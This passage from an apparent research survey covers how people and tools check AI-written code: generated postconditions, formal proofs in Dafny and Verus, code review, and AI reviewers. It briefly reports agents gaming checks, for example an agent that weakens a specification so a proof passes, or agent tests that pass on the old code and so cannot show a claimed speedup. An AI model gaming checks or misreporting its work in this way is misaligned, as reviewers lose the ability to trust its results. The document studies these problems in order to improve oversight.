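where c(i) is the output of program c for input i. To get realistic mistakes, they had GPT-3.5 attempt each problem many times and kept the attempts that failed a test. They also asked it for deliberately faulty programs, which turned out to be easier to catch.

The share of wrong programs that an assertion catches depends heavily on what it checks. In a sample of 900 of GPT-4's simpler postconditions, the most common check was on the answer's type, such as whether it is a whole number. Assertions of this kind caught 27% of the wrong programs on average, while those that required part of the answer to equal a value calculated from the input caught 89%.

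*Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025) compared scores like these with human judgment on only 20 specifications and found that they agreed. But a postcondition that catches every wrong program in a sample may still miss others. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) checked more strictly, using a program verifier, and found that only 7% to 12% of the postconditions written with Endres and colleagues' method were complete. When the models also had to state what the function may assume about its inputs, the figure was 14% to 30%.

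### Catching real bugs

Defects4J is a collection of past bugs in large Java projects, with the faulty code, the corrected code and tests that expose each bug. Endres and colleagues counted a bug as caught if a generated postcondition held in every test of the corrected code and failed in some test of the faulty code. In their 2024 study, the postconditions caught 64 of 525 bugs, or about 12%. This total combines results from two models, two prompts and ten attempts per function. GPT-4 with its better prompt caught 47, or 9%.

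One of the bugs was in a function that wraps text. Its documentation gave the number of characters to display per line, but some lines came out longer. GPT-4 turned the documentation into an assertion that no line exceeds the given width, and the faulty program violated it. GPT-4 could write this assertion without seeing the code.

Newer work has not clearly raised the share of bugs caught. SpecProbe caught 80 of 726 Defects4J bugs, or 11%, though it used a much smaller model and a different selection of bugs. In 95% of these cases, the error report from the original failing test didn't include the function that contained the fault, so the assertion gave developers a better place to look. But Zhang and colleagues tested only functions that the eventual fix had changed. A developer who doesn't yet know where the bug is would have to check many more functions.

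*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tested five models on writing postconditions for 420 functions from 121 open-source projects. A set of postconditions counted as complete if it accepted the correct program and rejected every faulty variant, of which there were more than 20 per function on average. GPT-5 did best, producing complete sets for at most 17% of the Python functions and 43% of the Java functions. Current models would probably do better, but for the models tested, writing a true assertion was much easier than writing one strong enough to reject every faulty variant.

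Many of the generated assertions are also false. In the Defects4J study, 73% of GPT-4's postconditions compiled when it could see the faulty code, but only 39% passed all the tests on the corrected code. So nearly half of those that compiled would have raised false alarms or failed in some other way. The corrected code for an old bug shows which assertions to throw out, but new software has no corrected version yet. Zhang and colleagues note that a violation may mean that the code, the assertion or the documentation is wrong. SpecProbe leaves that decision to a developer and doesn't try to repair the violated assertion, because a repair could hide a real bug.

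### Can people tell a bad assertion from a good one?

All this assumes that people can spot a bad assertion. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this on 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, one at a time, with a description and an AI-written postcondition. They were told that the function was right and asked whether the postcondition was correct, meaning sound. The study used 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect postcondition.

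Participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, about what guessing would achieve. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Neither Python experience nor experience writing assertions predicted who did better.

This makes approval a weak filter. Suppose 80% of a model's assertions are correct. A programmer with these error rates approves 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the incorrect ones, so the share of correct assertions among those approved is

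0.8 × 0.74 / (0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.51) ≈ 85%

The review has raised the share of correct assertions by only five percentage points and thrown away about a quarter of the good ones.

Participants' accuracy differed most between correct and incorrect postconditions for a function that returns the shared elements of two lists, each once and in ascending order. Of those who saw the correct postcondition, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one rejected it. The incorrect postcondition compares the answer with a list built from the first input, but doesn't remove repeats from that list. For `[1,1,2]` and `[1,4]`, the right answer is `[1]`, but the postcondition requires `[1,1]`. The correct postcondition has the gap that Lahiri found in GPT-4's specification, and would accept an empty list every time. Participants also rated how completely each postcondition described its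 function. For the correct postconditions, these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the share of wrong programs the postconditions caught.

Some of the postconditions came with an explanation in ordinary English, but even accurate explanations did not significantly improve people's judgments. Explanations that left out one of the postcondition's conditions led to worse judgments than accurate ones did, and made people more confident than having no explanation. A tool that translates assertions into English for a shopkeeper may therefore make them easier to approve without helping the shopkeeper judge them.

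Ten more programmers thought aloud while judging five postconditions each. They often compared the postcondition with the description clause by clause, which works better when a clause is missing than when every clause seems to be there but one is subtly wrong. Participants used a counterexample in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged a postcondition incorrect, but in 14 of the 18 they already suspected a mistake and were confirming it.

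The experiment may exaggerate the problem. The postconditions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the researchers left out trivial ones, some of which would have been easy to judge. Participants also had to work out what someone else's function should do, whereas a user already knows what they want. But the functions were short, and Kaufman and colleagues expect people to do worse with more complex code.

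### Examples or general rules?

A concrete example should be easier to judge than a postcondition because the mistake is visible. Someone who wants each shared number once can see that `[2,2]` is wrong. To reject the faulty postcondition, they have to think of an input with a repeated number and apply the postcondition to it. In Fakhoury and colleagues' study, both tests for one task had wrong outputs, and everyone asked to judge them said "no". But only about five people saw each test in that form, and people misjudge examples too, as the participants who wrote 3 for `[1,2,4,6]` did.

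Neither study answers the question, because neither gave people both forms. TiCoder's 84% is the share of tasks in which participants picked the right program, while the 74% and 49% are shares of postconditions that different people judged correctly, on mostly different functions. A direct comparison would use the same functions and mistakes throughout, showing some participants a faulty postcondition and others an input and output on which it fails.

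Lahiri points out that tests can validate postconditions, so a tool can also use the two together. Suppose the user has approved the example in which `[1,2,2]` and `[2,2,3]` give `[2]`. A computer can run the faulty postcondition on this example and find that it requires `[2,2]`, so nobody has to read the postcondition to find the mistake that 90% of participants missed. The tool can also look for gaps by altering an approved answer and asking the user about any change that the postcondition accepts. If it asked whether `[1,2,3]` and `[2,3,4]` may give an empty list, the user would say no, and the missing clause would be obvious. However, the check depends on which examples the user has approved. If the only one were `[2,3]` for `[1,2,3]` and `[2,3,4]`, the faulty postcondition would have passed, because neither list contains a repeated number.

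## Formal specifications and who checks them

Approved examples cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. A formal specification can cover every input, and a computer can check a proof that the code meets it. In languages such as Dafny, Verus and Lean, a programmer or an AI model writes the specification in logic next to the code, and the verifier accepts the pair only when the proof is complete. Somebody still has to read the specification, but they can know that the code meets it without reading the proof or even the code.

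### What a proof establishes

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, divides a verified program into a specification, an implementation and a proof. The specification usually has a postcondition and a *precondition*, which is a condition on the inputs. If P(i) means that input i meets the precondition, and φ(i, o), as before, that the postcondition accepts o, a Dafny proof establishes that

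for every input i with P(i) true, the program finishes and returns an output o with φ(i, o) true

Dafny and Verus (which checks Rust programs) turn the code and its specification into logical formulas and pass them to an automatic solver. Because a loop may run any number of times, the solver needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the invariant is that the variable m holds the largest number seen so far. When the loop reaches the end of the list, m must be the largest number in it. In Lean, the proof writer uses commands to guide the prover through the proof step by step.

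The guarantee covers only inputs that meet the precondition, so if no input can meet it, any program passes. It doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out, such as how long the program takes. It also depends on the tools, and *DSpec2Test* (2026) notes that the step that compiles Dafny into languages such as C# and Java is unverified. The proof doesn't include domain knowledge, so a verified version of the shopkeeper's program would still send two letters to the customer with two accounts.

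Even experts leave things out of specifications. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) describes IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. The program carried out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. Other researchers disabled the code that detects repeated requests, and Dafny still accepted the program. A payment system with the same gap could charge a customer twice for one order and still have a valid proof of correctness.

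### A specification that an empty list satisfies

The gap in GPT-4's specification for the shared elements of two lists comes down to a single symbol in this Dafny clause:

`ensures forall n :: n in result ==> (InArray(a, n) && InArray(b, n))`

The symbol `==>` means "implies", so every number in the result must be in both lists. The only other clause forbids repeats. Dafny would accept a program that ignores its inputs and always returns an empty list, even though the right answer for `[3,4,5,6]` and `[5,7,4,10]` is `[4,5]`. An implication is true whenever its left side is false, and "n is in the result" is false for every n when the result is empty. An empty list also has no repeats.

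As Lahiri explains, the clause needs "if and only if", which Dafny writes as `<==>`:

`ensures forall n :: n in result <==> (InArray(a, n) && InArray(b, n))`

The table shows what happens to the empty result.

| n | In the result? | In both lists? | With `==>` | With `<==>` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | No | True | True |
| 4 | No | Yes | True | False |
| 5 | No | Yes | True | False |

The corrected specification still allows both `[4,5]` and `[5,4]`, which is fine if the user doesn't care about order. But the specification is wrong for a user who wants the shared elements of `[1,2,2]` and `[2,2,3]` to be `[2,2]`, and Dafny can't determine which result the user wants.

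### Checking a specification before there is a program

Because a computer can't check a clause about every number n by trying each one, Lahiri gives the Dafny verifier a stand-in for the program. The stand-in assumes that the inputs are the lists from an example and returns the example's answer. If Dafny can prove the postconditions for this stand-in, the specification accepts the right answer. If the stand-in returns an altered answer, such as `[4]`, the proof should fail.

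The examples can catch a specification based on the wrong reading. For a version of "remove duplicates" in which every repeated number should disappear, GPT-4 wrote a specification that kept one copy of each, which failed the check. The altered answers catch missing clauses. One specification for finding the largest difference between any two numbers in a list required only that no difference exceed the answer, so a much larger number would also pass. The method sometimes fails on good specifications because certain definitions are hard for solvers to handle, such as a count defined in terms of the count for the rest of the list. Lahiri's prototype could handle 64 of 153 specifications.

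*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured which mistakes in specifications go undetected when the specifications are tested on examples. The study took specifications that matched a trusted reference and made 943 variants, each with one known change. It then tested the variants on correct outputs, wrong outputs and invalid inputs, using an average of about 15 cases per task.

| Effect of the change | Variants caught |
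|---|---|
| Excludes valid inputs | 391 of 394 |
| Admits invalid inputs | 46 of 62 |
| Allows wrong outputs | 334 of 415 |
| Forbids acceptable outputs | 0 of 72 |

The examples didn't catch the last group because the researchers kept a variant only if the existing program still met it, and the correct outputs came from a reference program that presumably behaved the same way. If a program happens to sort its results, a specification that demands sorted results will pass every example taken from that program, even if the user would accept any order. The specification will then reject a faster program that doesn't sort.

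#### Translating the specification back into prose

A language model can also translate the specification into ordinary English so that it can be compared with the original request. In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one model translates the specification without seeing the request, and a second model compares the two texts. In one test, the request was to remove the front element of a list, but the translation described a result with "all elements except the last one", and the second model detected the difference.

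The translator must not be given the request, because it tends to repeat the request's wording. When Amster and colleagues gave the translator the request, the share of faulty specifications that the method caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. On 362 Dafny specifications, claimcheck accepted about 92% of the faithful ones and rejected 94.5% of the faulty ones, an average of 93%. A single model given both the request and the specification averaged 84%, or 89% when it was also given a list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches.

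The advantage may not last, because with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a version of claimcheck did about as well as a single call to the same model with the list. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier study, Mathesis, in which translating back did worse than direct comparison. Each of their own tests used a single short specification or theorem. A faithful translation shows only that the specification matches the request, which may itself be ambiguous.

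#### Agreement among code, comments and annotations

Once there is code, a tool can compare it with other descriptions of the program. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) starts with code, an English comment describing it, and annotations that state its preconditions and postconditions. It tries to reconstruct each of the three from each of the others, except that it uses Dafny to prove directly that the code meets the annotations.

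| From | To | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Annotations | Dafny proves that the code meets the annotations. |
| Annotations | Code | GPT-4 writes new code, and Clover compares outputs on five inputs. |
| Comment | Annotations | GPT-4 writes new annotations, and Dafny tries to prove them equivalent to the old ones. |
| Annotations | Comment | GPT-4 writes a new comment and judges whether it matches the old one. |
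| Code | Comment | GPT-4 does the same, starting from the code. |
| Comment | Code | GPT-4 writes new code, and Clover compares outputs on five inputs. |

With up to ten attempts at each check, Clover accepted 52 of 60 correct textbook programs (87%) and none of their 240 faulty variants, although Dafny had accepted all the variants. The most useful check was usually the one that rebuilds annotations from the comment, because Dafny compares the rebuilt annotations with the originals exactly. This check rejected only half the variants in which the comment and the annotations had the same gap, but other checks caught the rest. GPT-4's comparisons of comments were weaker and often overlooked missing details.

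Clover can't detect a misunderstanding that all three descriptions share, such as a wrong reading of "remove duplicates". Sun and colleagues assume that a precise description of the intended behaviour already exists, and they left out variants in which all three descriptions had changed.

### Twenty internet formats

Internet standards come close to meeting that assumption. *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) turned the prose of such standards into verified *parsers*, programs that check whether an incoming message has the right format. Mistakes in parsers are dangerous because attackers can choose the input. In 2019, Linux developers fixed a memory error in a parser for TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, after the parser had been in use for nearly 20 years.

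In 3DGen, one AI agent reads the standard, another writes a description of the format in a small language called 3D, and a third runs the tools and reports errors. A solver generates test messages from the description, and Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, labels each message valid or invalid. The agents revise the description until it agrees with the labels. An existing tool, EverParse, then turns the description into C code, with a proof that the code is memory-safe and accepts exactly the messages the description allows.

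The researchers tried 20 formats, with five attempts at each. For nine of them, at least one description agreed with all of Wireshark's labels. For the other 11, they found that Wireshark didn't fully enforce the standards, so they corrected the labels by hand, which sometimes took judgment. For example, the standard for RTP, which carries audio and video, gives its version number as 2 without clearly requiring every message to contain a 2, and the researchers decided to treat this as a requirement. 3DGen then produced a matching description for every format.

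Tests can also fail to reveal a missing constraint. EverParse's developers had already written descriptions of seven of the formats by hand. Comparing these with 3DGen's descriptions showed that, for two formats, 3DGen's agreed with Wireshark but lacked a necessary constraint. For three other formats, the comparison exposed mistakes in the handwritten descriptions.

Message formats suit this approach unusually well because a committee has already agreed on the requirements and written them down. Each test has a yes-or-no answer, and an existing program, Wireshark, can supply most of the answers. The language is also small enough for a solver to determine whether two descriptions accept the same messages and, if they don't, to produce a message that only one accepts. A shop's refund policy, by contrast, rarely has a published standard, and there is no comparable program to label the test cases.

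### Proving code and capturing intent

AI models have become much better at proving that code meets a given specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write verified code from formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On the narrower task of verification in Dafny alone, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. These figures are from September 2025, so current models probably do better.

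Adding a plain-language description of the task didn't significantly improve the results. The models could satisfy the specification without knowing what the program was for. According to Amster and colleagues, the benchmark's makers reviewed their specifications by hand and found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were badly translated from the original task. A program proved to meet one of those specifications may therefore fail to do the original task.

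Proofs have also moved beyond single functions. *VeriStruct* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) verified data structures in Rust, such as a fixed-size queue that reuses its memory. The functions in a data structure share data, so the model also has to specify what the data represent and which conditions every function must preserve. VeriStruct fully verified 10 of 11 modules, and 128 of 129 functions. The user supplies the code and a set of tests, and Verus must prove that the tests follow from the generated specifications. If Verus can't prove a test, VeriStruct prompts the model to strengthen the relevant postcondition. The tests rule out trivial specifications, but the specifications capture the user's intent only as far as the tests do.

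Models do worse when they also have to write the specification. In Allaham and colleagues' Lean study, even the best result left about a third of the tasks unsolved. In VerusEval, Wang and colleagues had models write specifications and proofs for 762 functions. Verus accepted about half of the 13,716 attempts. Of the accepted attempts that the researchers could assess, only 42% passed checks for trivial specifications, wrong behaviour on examples, and differences from a reference. Nearly a quarter failed on the examples. Many of the other failures occurred only because Verus couldn't prove that the specification matched the reference, so those specifications may still be correct.

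A higher rate of accepted proofs didn't reliably mean better specifications. With the same system and tasks, DeepSeek-Reasoner's acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher than Llama 4 Maverick's, but its specifications matched the reference no more often. Wang and colleagues also reviewed 61 suspicious reference specifications and judged 36 of them probably defective. After they repaired one, 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed to match it were equivalent to the repaired version.

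Silva and colleagues look for weak specifications without using a reference. Their tool, DafnyCert, makes small changes to a verified program and keeps the versions that Dafny still accepts. It then searches for an input on which one of these versions gives a different output from the original. One program was meant to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its specification required only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the program returned 462. Dafny also accepted a version that always returned 0.

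One benchmark includes specifications labelled strong because a language model had been asked to write them that way. Among 359 of its single-function programs with that label, 70% had specifications that allowed more than one output for some input. Human reviewers did better on a different benchmark, but about a tenth of the specifications they had labelled strong had the same weakness. DafnyCert tests whether a specification allows only one output, which may not be the output the user wanted. It classes the corrected shared-elements specification as weak, because two orders are possible, and it would class a specification that allows only the wrong answer as strong. The pair of outputs it produces may be its most useful result, because someone who can't read Dafny can still say whether the ladder needs 462 more rungs or none.

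### Whether proofs will become ordinary

Sun and colleagues, in VeriStruct, attribute the limited use of program verification to the effort and expertise needed to write annotations. If AI can do that work with little human effort, a team could ask for a proof as routinely as it now runs tests. Someone would still have to judge whether each specification describes what the user wanted. If an agent verified 100 functions overnight and the owner needed five minutes to judge each specification, the review would take more than eight hours.

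The owner doesn't have to read all of them, however. When one function uses another, Dafny relies only on the second function's specification, and separately checks that the second function meets it. If the outermost function is proved to meet the right specification, the specifications inside it don't have to be complete. People need to judge only the outermost specifications and the definitions these use. Lahiri similarly argues that one well-chosen condition on a whole module can replace hundreds of specifications for single functions. For the shop, that condition might be that the charges for an order never exceed its total.

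Other requirements are much harder to express in logic. A designer can formally specify that the "Pay" button stays disabled while a payment is in progress, but not that the page should look trustworthy, and two customers may disagree about whether it does. Lahiri also considers it an open question what a postcondition should mean for a machine-learning system or for code that responds to events as they arrive.

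Specifications also have to change when users' needs change. When the shop starts letting customers split an order between two cards, the new code will fail verification against the rule of one charge per order, which usefully exposes the conflict. But an agent that is free to edit the specification can make the proof succeed by weakening the rule too far, for instance by dropping the limit on charges. Even if the new version is easy to verify, the owner still has to approve the new rule. When people are still working out what they want from the software, the rules may change too often to be worth writing formally. Proofs are therefore likely to become common first where rules are stable and breaking them has serious consequences, as with payments, access rights and file formats, while people continue to judge the screens by using them.

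## People reading and judging AI-written code

Most software has no proof of correctness, and the main human check on it is *code review*, in which a programmer reads a change before it becomes part of the program. The change arrives as a *pull request*, a proposal to alter a shared code base. A *maintainer*, one of the people responsible for the project, either accepts ("merges") it or sends it back.

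The reviewer first reads what the change is for, then the *diff*, which shows the lines it adds and removes. Automatic tests have usually run by then. The reviewer may also look at the surrounding code, try the program out, or ask the author to explain a choice. Finding bugs is only part of the purpose. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites research at Microsoft in which most review comments were about style, small improvements and the author's intent. Reviews also teach programmers about code their colleagues wrote.

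### What the code shows and what it doesn't

Suppose a pull request contains the shop's retry function. From the diff, a reviewer can tell whether the function sends a reference number with every attempt, handles errors, and duplicates something the project already has. The diff doesn't show whether the payment service ignores a reference number it has already charged, so the reviewer has to look that up or test it. Only the owner can say how many times the shop should retry before it tells the customer the payment failed.

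*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* gives an idea of how often a reviewer needs to know the programming language and how often they need to know what the user wanted. The researchers collected 191 bugs made by DeepSeek V4 Flash and 203 made by Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of hard Python tasks, and translated the faulty programs into structured English. Two experienced programmers judged that 82% to 83% of the bugs were visible in the English version. Spotting the rest took knowledge of Python and its libraries. But 44% to 47% of the visible bugs arose because the request had left something open, as when a program dropped records that the user expected to keep. Any reviewer could see from the English that the program dropped those records, but they would have to know what the user wanted to recognize this as a bug.

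Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used language models to sort a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads, then built a theory of how coding agents change review. Many practitioners complained that nobody could tell them why an agent's code was the way it was, whereas a reviewer can ask a colleague about code the colleague wrote. These are opinions rather than measurements, and some of the texts may themselves be AI-written.

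In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Roy (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. They did not treat AI authorship as a reason to reject a change. The work a review took depended on whether the contributor had limited the change's scope, given a reason grounded in the project, and supplied evidence beyond the automated tests. It also depended on whether a person would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged.

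### Changes that pass the tests and fail review

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in March 2026 on whether maintainers would accept code that had passed a benchmark's tests. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects and uses tests to check whether a fix works. Four maintainers from three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them which were which, though they may have recognised some of the human fixes or guessed from the style.

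The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, which suggests that part of their judgment was a matter of taste. METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for each model's work by the rate for the human fixes:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of the model's changes accepted / 0.68

If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate would be 0.34/0.68, or 50%. The test pass rate needs no adjustment, because all the human fixes pass.

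Averaged over five models, the test pass rate was 35 percentage points higher than the maintainers' raw acceptance rate and 24 points higher than the adjusted one. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests. The estimated length of task at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an even chance of success, measured by how long the task takes a person, was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by maintainers.

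The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as strict with a sound AI change as with a sound human one. If they recognised some human fixes and were lenient with them, 68% is too high and the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or contained bugs, and some broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The acceptance rate hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many changes that would have failed the tests with the older model now passed them and were rejected only for quality. GPT-5's code was clearly lower in quality than that of Anthropic's models.

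METR warns against reading the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas a human contributor could. METR expects better prompting would fix many of the problems. The newest model tested dates from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current agents. The review conditions were also unusual, because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, and METR favoured the agents by asking maintainers to overlook missing tests.

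Two later studies instead examined agents' changes after maintainers had merged them. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 such pull requests and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the agents' changes would. When merged, the changes that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others. The agent that wrote the original change supplied about 70% of the fixes.

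*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes in which an agent was supposed to make a program faster. Only 18 met the study's standard for a real improvement. In 14, automatically generated tests revealed a change in behavior that the pull request didn't mention. The agents had supplied tests with 28 of the changes, but in 17 cases those tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the program had become faster.

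### More code and less understanding

Reviewers also have much more to read. Houck (2026) reports in *What are code reviews even for?* that changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year, and significant lines per human-submitted change rose by 106%. Together these would mean about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling.

Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*, reports on a November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. The survey covered 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom answered every question.

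| Statement about AI-written code | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Developers still review most or all of it by hand before merging | 82% |
| I am very confident that I understand it as well as human-written code | 26% |
| I understand the intent but not every detail | 58% |
| I mostly check that it runs and passes tests | 11% |
| Reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny | 68% |
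| Review capacity is the biggest bottleneck in delivering software | 45% |

CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, sponsored the survey and gains if companies see human review as a bottleneck. The answers are also self-reported, and only 22% of respondents said their organisations counted the defects that reached users. But the results in the first two rows don't make anyone look good. If they are right, most teams still read the code, but few of the people involved are sure they understand it.

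Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that in mid-2025 more than half of merged agent pull requests in public code repositories had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. However, for 40% of agent pull requests, the only person who looked was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 22% of human ones. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

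Volunteers do much of the work of reviewing AI-written code. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests…*, tracked low-value AI contributions that maintainers had labelled "slop". The number of these contributions began to climb in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers typically closed them within three days, mostly without giving a reason. The reasons they did give ranged from a failure to build to "looks AI to me".

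Practitioners in *3100 Opinions* also say that tidy, conventional code makes them less careful. The study did not test this experimentally, but it fits Kaufman and colleagues' finding that programmers confidently accepted about half of the faulty assertions they saw. Training a model on human approval, which a later section covers, may make it more likely to produce such code.

### Translating the code into English

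One way to help reviewers is to give them something easier to read than code. Verifiable literate programming, which researchers at the University of Hong Kong described in July 2026, is meant for both programmers and people who can't program.

1. A language model writes a Python program from the user's request, along with assertions about what the program should do.
2. Fixed rules translate the program into structured English, such as "For each document in document_collection, extract keywords from document". The rules preserve the order of the steps and the conditions under which they run. A model describes only the parts that the rules can't make readable, such as calls to software libraries.
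3. The tool matches each part of the request with lines of the English version. It looks for requested steps that are missing, steps that nobody requested, and choices that the request left open. If the request was to "combine" two scores and the program averages them, the tool marks the line.
4. The user sees the marked lines, each with a question, and can accept a suggested correction, keep the line or explain what they want. The tool then changes the program to match.
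5. Once the user has approved the English version, a program called a bounded model checker searches for inputs on which the code violates the approved assertions.

An ordinary AI-written summary could leave out the line that contains the mistake. The fixed rules make this much less likely and let the user judge most mistakes from one line and the lines next to it.

On two benchmarks, the method raised the share of correct programs from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the model and benchmark. These results come from simulated users who had access to the reference solution. The study with real people had only eight participants, four professional programmers and four people with little programming experience. They worked on eight tasks that the model had failed at first, using this method for some and three other methods, including ClarifyGPT and TiCoder, for the rest. Only two people tried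 each method on each task. The success rate with real users was between the two tested models' rates with simulated users. Participants rated the method highest for finding problems and understanding the code, but it slowed them down on short tasks.

The number of questions may be a bigger obstacle. With GPT-5.4, the tool asked about nine questions on a typical short program and 86 on a finance program, roughly one for every four lines of code. Answering all 86 at 30 seconds each would take 43 minutes. Between 55% and 66% of the questions led to a change in the code, so most were worth asking, but a user who tires partway through may approve the rest without thinking.

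The method also can't reveal a requirement that appears in neither the request nor the program. One task was to write a program that deletes certain files and records their names in a log. The benchmark's tests required the program to use Python's own logging tool, which wasn't in the request, so nothing in the English version looked wrong.

### AI reviewers

Another way to save people's time is to have a second model review the code. In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code, partly by having people insert bugs for it to detect. People who used CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, but the model also reported bugs that didn't exist. AI review has since become common. In LeadDev's survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on agents to review code that the same agents wrote.

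*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) argues that using an AI model to review AI-written code is circular when the reviewer has no specification, because both models judge the code by the same assumptions. Suppose an agent leaves a bug in 10% of its changes and a reviewer misses 20% of bugs on average. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the agent's, 2% of changes get through with a bug. If the reviewer shares every misconception that caused the bugs, it misses them all, and 10% of changes get through with a bug. A reviewer from another company may share fewer of the agent's misconceptions.

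Zietsman tested this in March 2026 with three small experiments, each using five short functions with one planted bug apiece. The bugs in the first were textbook mistakes, such as stopping a loop one step too early. Claude found all five bugs in each of five attempts.

The second used code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular trade. Claude always found three of the bugs, which had left clues in the code, and found a fourth in four attempts out of five. It never found the fifth, where a function estimated interest rates along a straight line although bond markets use a logarithmic method. That function was tidy and did what it appeared to do. In a first run, comments in the code had stated the conventions, which gave the reviewer a specification to check against, so Zietsman had to remove them.

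In the third experiment, four AI reviewers examined five more functions of this kind and found the bug in 57 of 100 attempts. One function swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. Claude called the swapped figures correct in all five attempts, while Gemini found the mistake every time. No reviewer ever noticed a violation of a medical coding rule about which codes can be used as a patient's main diagnosis.

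Tests Zietsman wrote in advance caught all 15 bugs, but Zietsman knew where the bugs were, so this isn't a fair comparison. A person planted each bug to illustrate the argument, and 15 functions are too few to estimate how often AI reviewers fail in practice. The experiments do show what kind of mistake AI reviewers are likely to miss. Violations of a company's private refund policy would be even harder to catch, since no model could have learned the policy from public text.

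*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested AI reviewers on agents' own mistakes instead of planted ones. In November 2026 the researchers had three Claude models review 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. After running stricter tests and rechecking the results, the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewers could read the project and run their own tests. The researchers ran each model at three settings that control how much work it does before it answers.

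| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 of 55 | 26 of 55 | 25 of 55 | 2 of 35 | 12 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36 of 55 | 33 of 55 | 27 of 55 | 3 of 35 | 4.7 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 of 55 | 35 of 55 | 28 of 55 | 4 of 35 | 0.8 cents |

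Even the best reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong patches. In practice most patches that reach a reviewer are right, so its effect on the whole stream is modest. The stricter tests reject about one in six of the Django patches that pass the original ones. At that rate, the share of correct patches among those Opus accepts at high effort is

0.833 × 33/35 / (0.833 × 33/35 + 0.167 × 25/55) ≈ 91%

compared with 83% if nobody reviewed them.

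However, some of the "wrong" patches may have been acceptable. The stricter tests derive from the project's official fix. A model compared these tests with the original problem reports and judged that the report clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 patches, and didn't require it for 32. The AI reviewers made the fewest mistakes on those 6. Excluding the 32 leaves too few patches to show whether more effort helps.

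Opus had also been trained on many of the official fixes. Given only the problem reports, it reproduced 67% of the new lines in those fixes. In reviews that seemed to be decided by its memory of a fix, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in other reviews, although those patches may have been harder to judge. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which uses AI reviewers in its own product, but the results don't favor AI reviewers.

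### Reading the code or judging what it does

Some programmers think that people should stop reading code and judge software by how it behaves. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, describes the "software factory", in which people neither write nor review the code and rely on automatic checks instead, although most teams still mix human and AI work. Monperrus wants to end compulsory human review, arguing that a person who faces hundreds of plausible lines approves them because the tests pass and real scrutiny would take too long, so the review delays the work without making it safer. Under this proposal, independent agents would review the code, and people would decide only on risky changes, new designs and code for which a named person is legally responsible.

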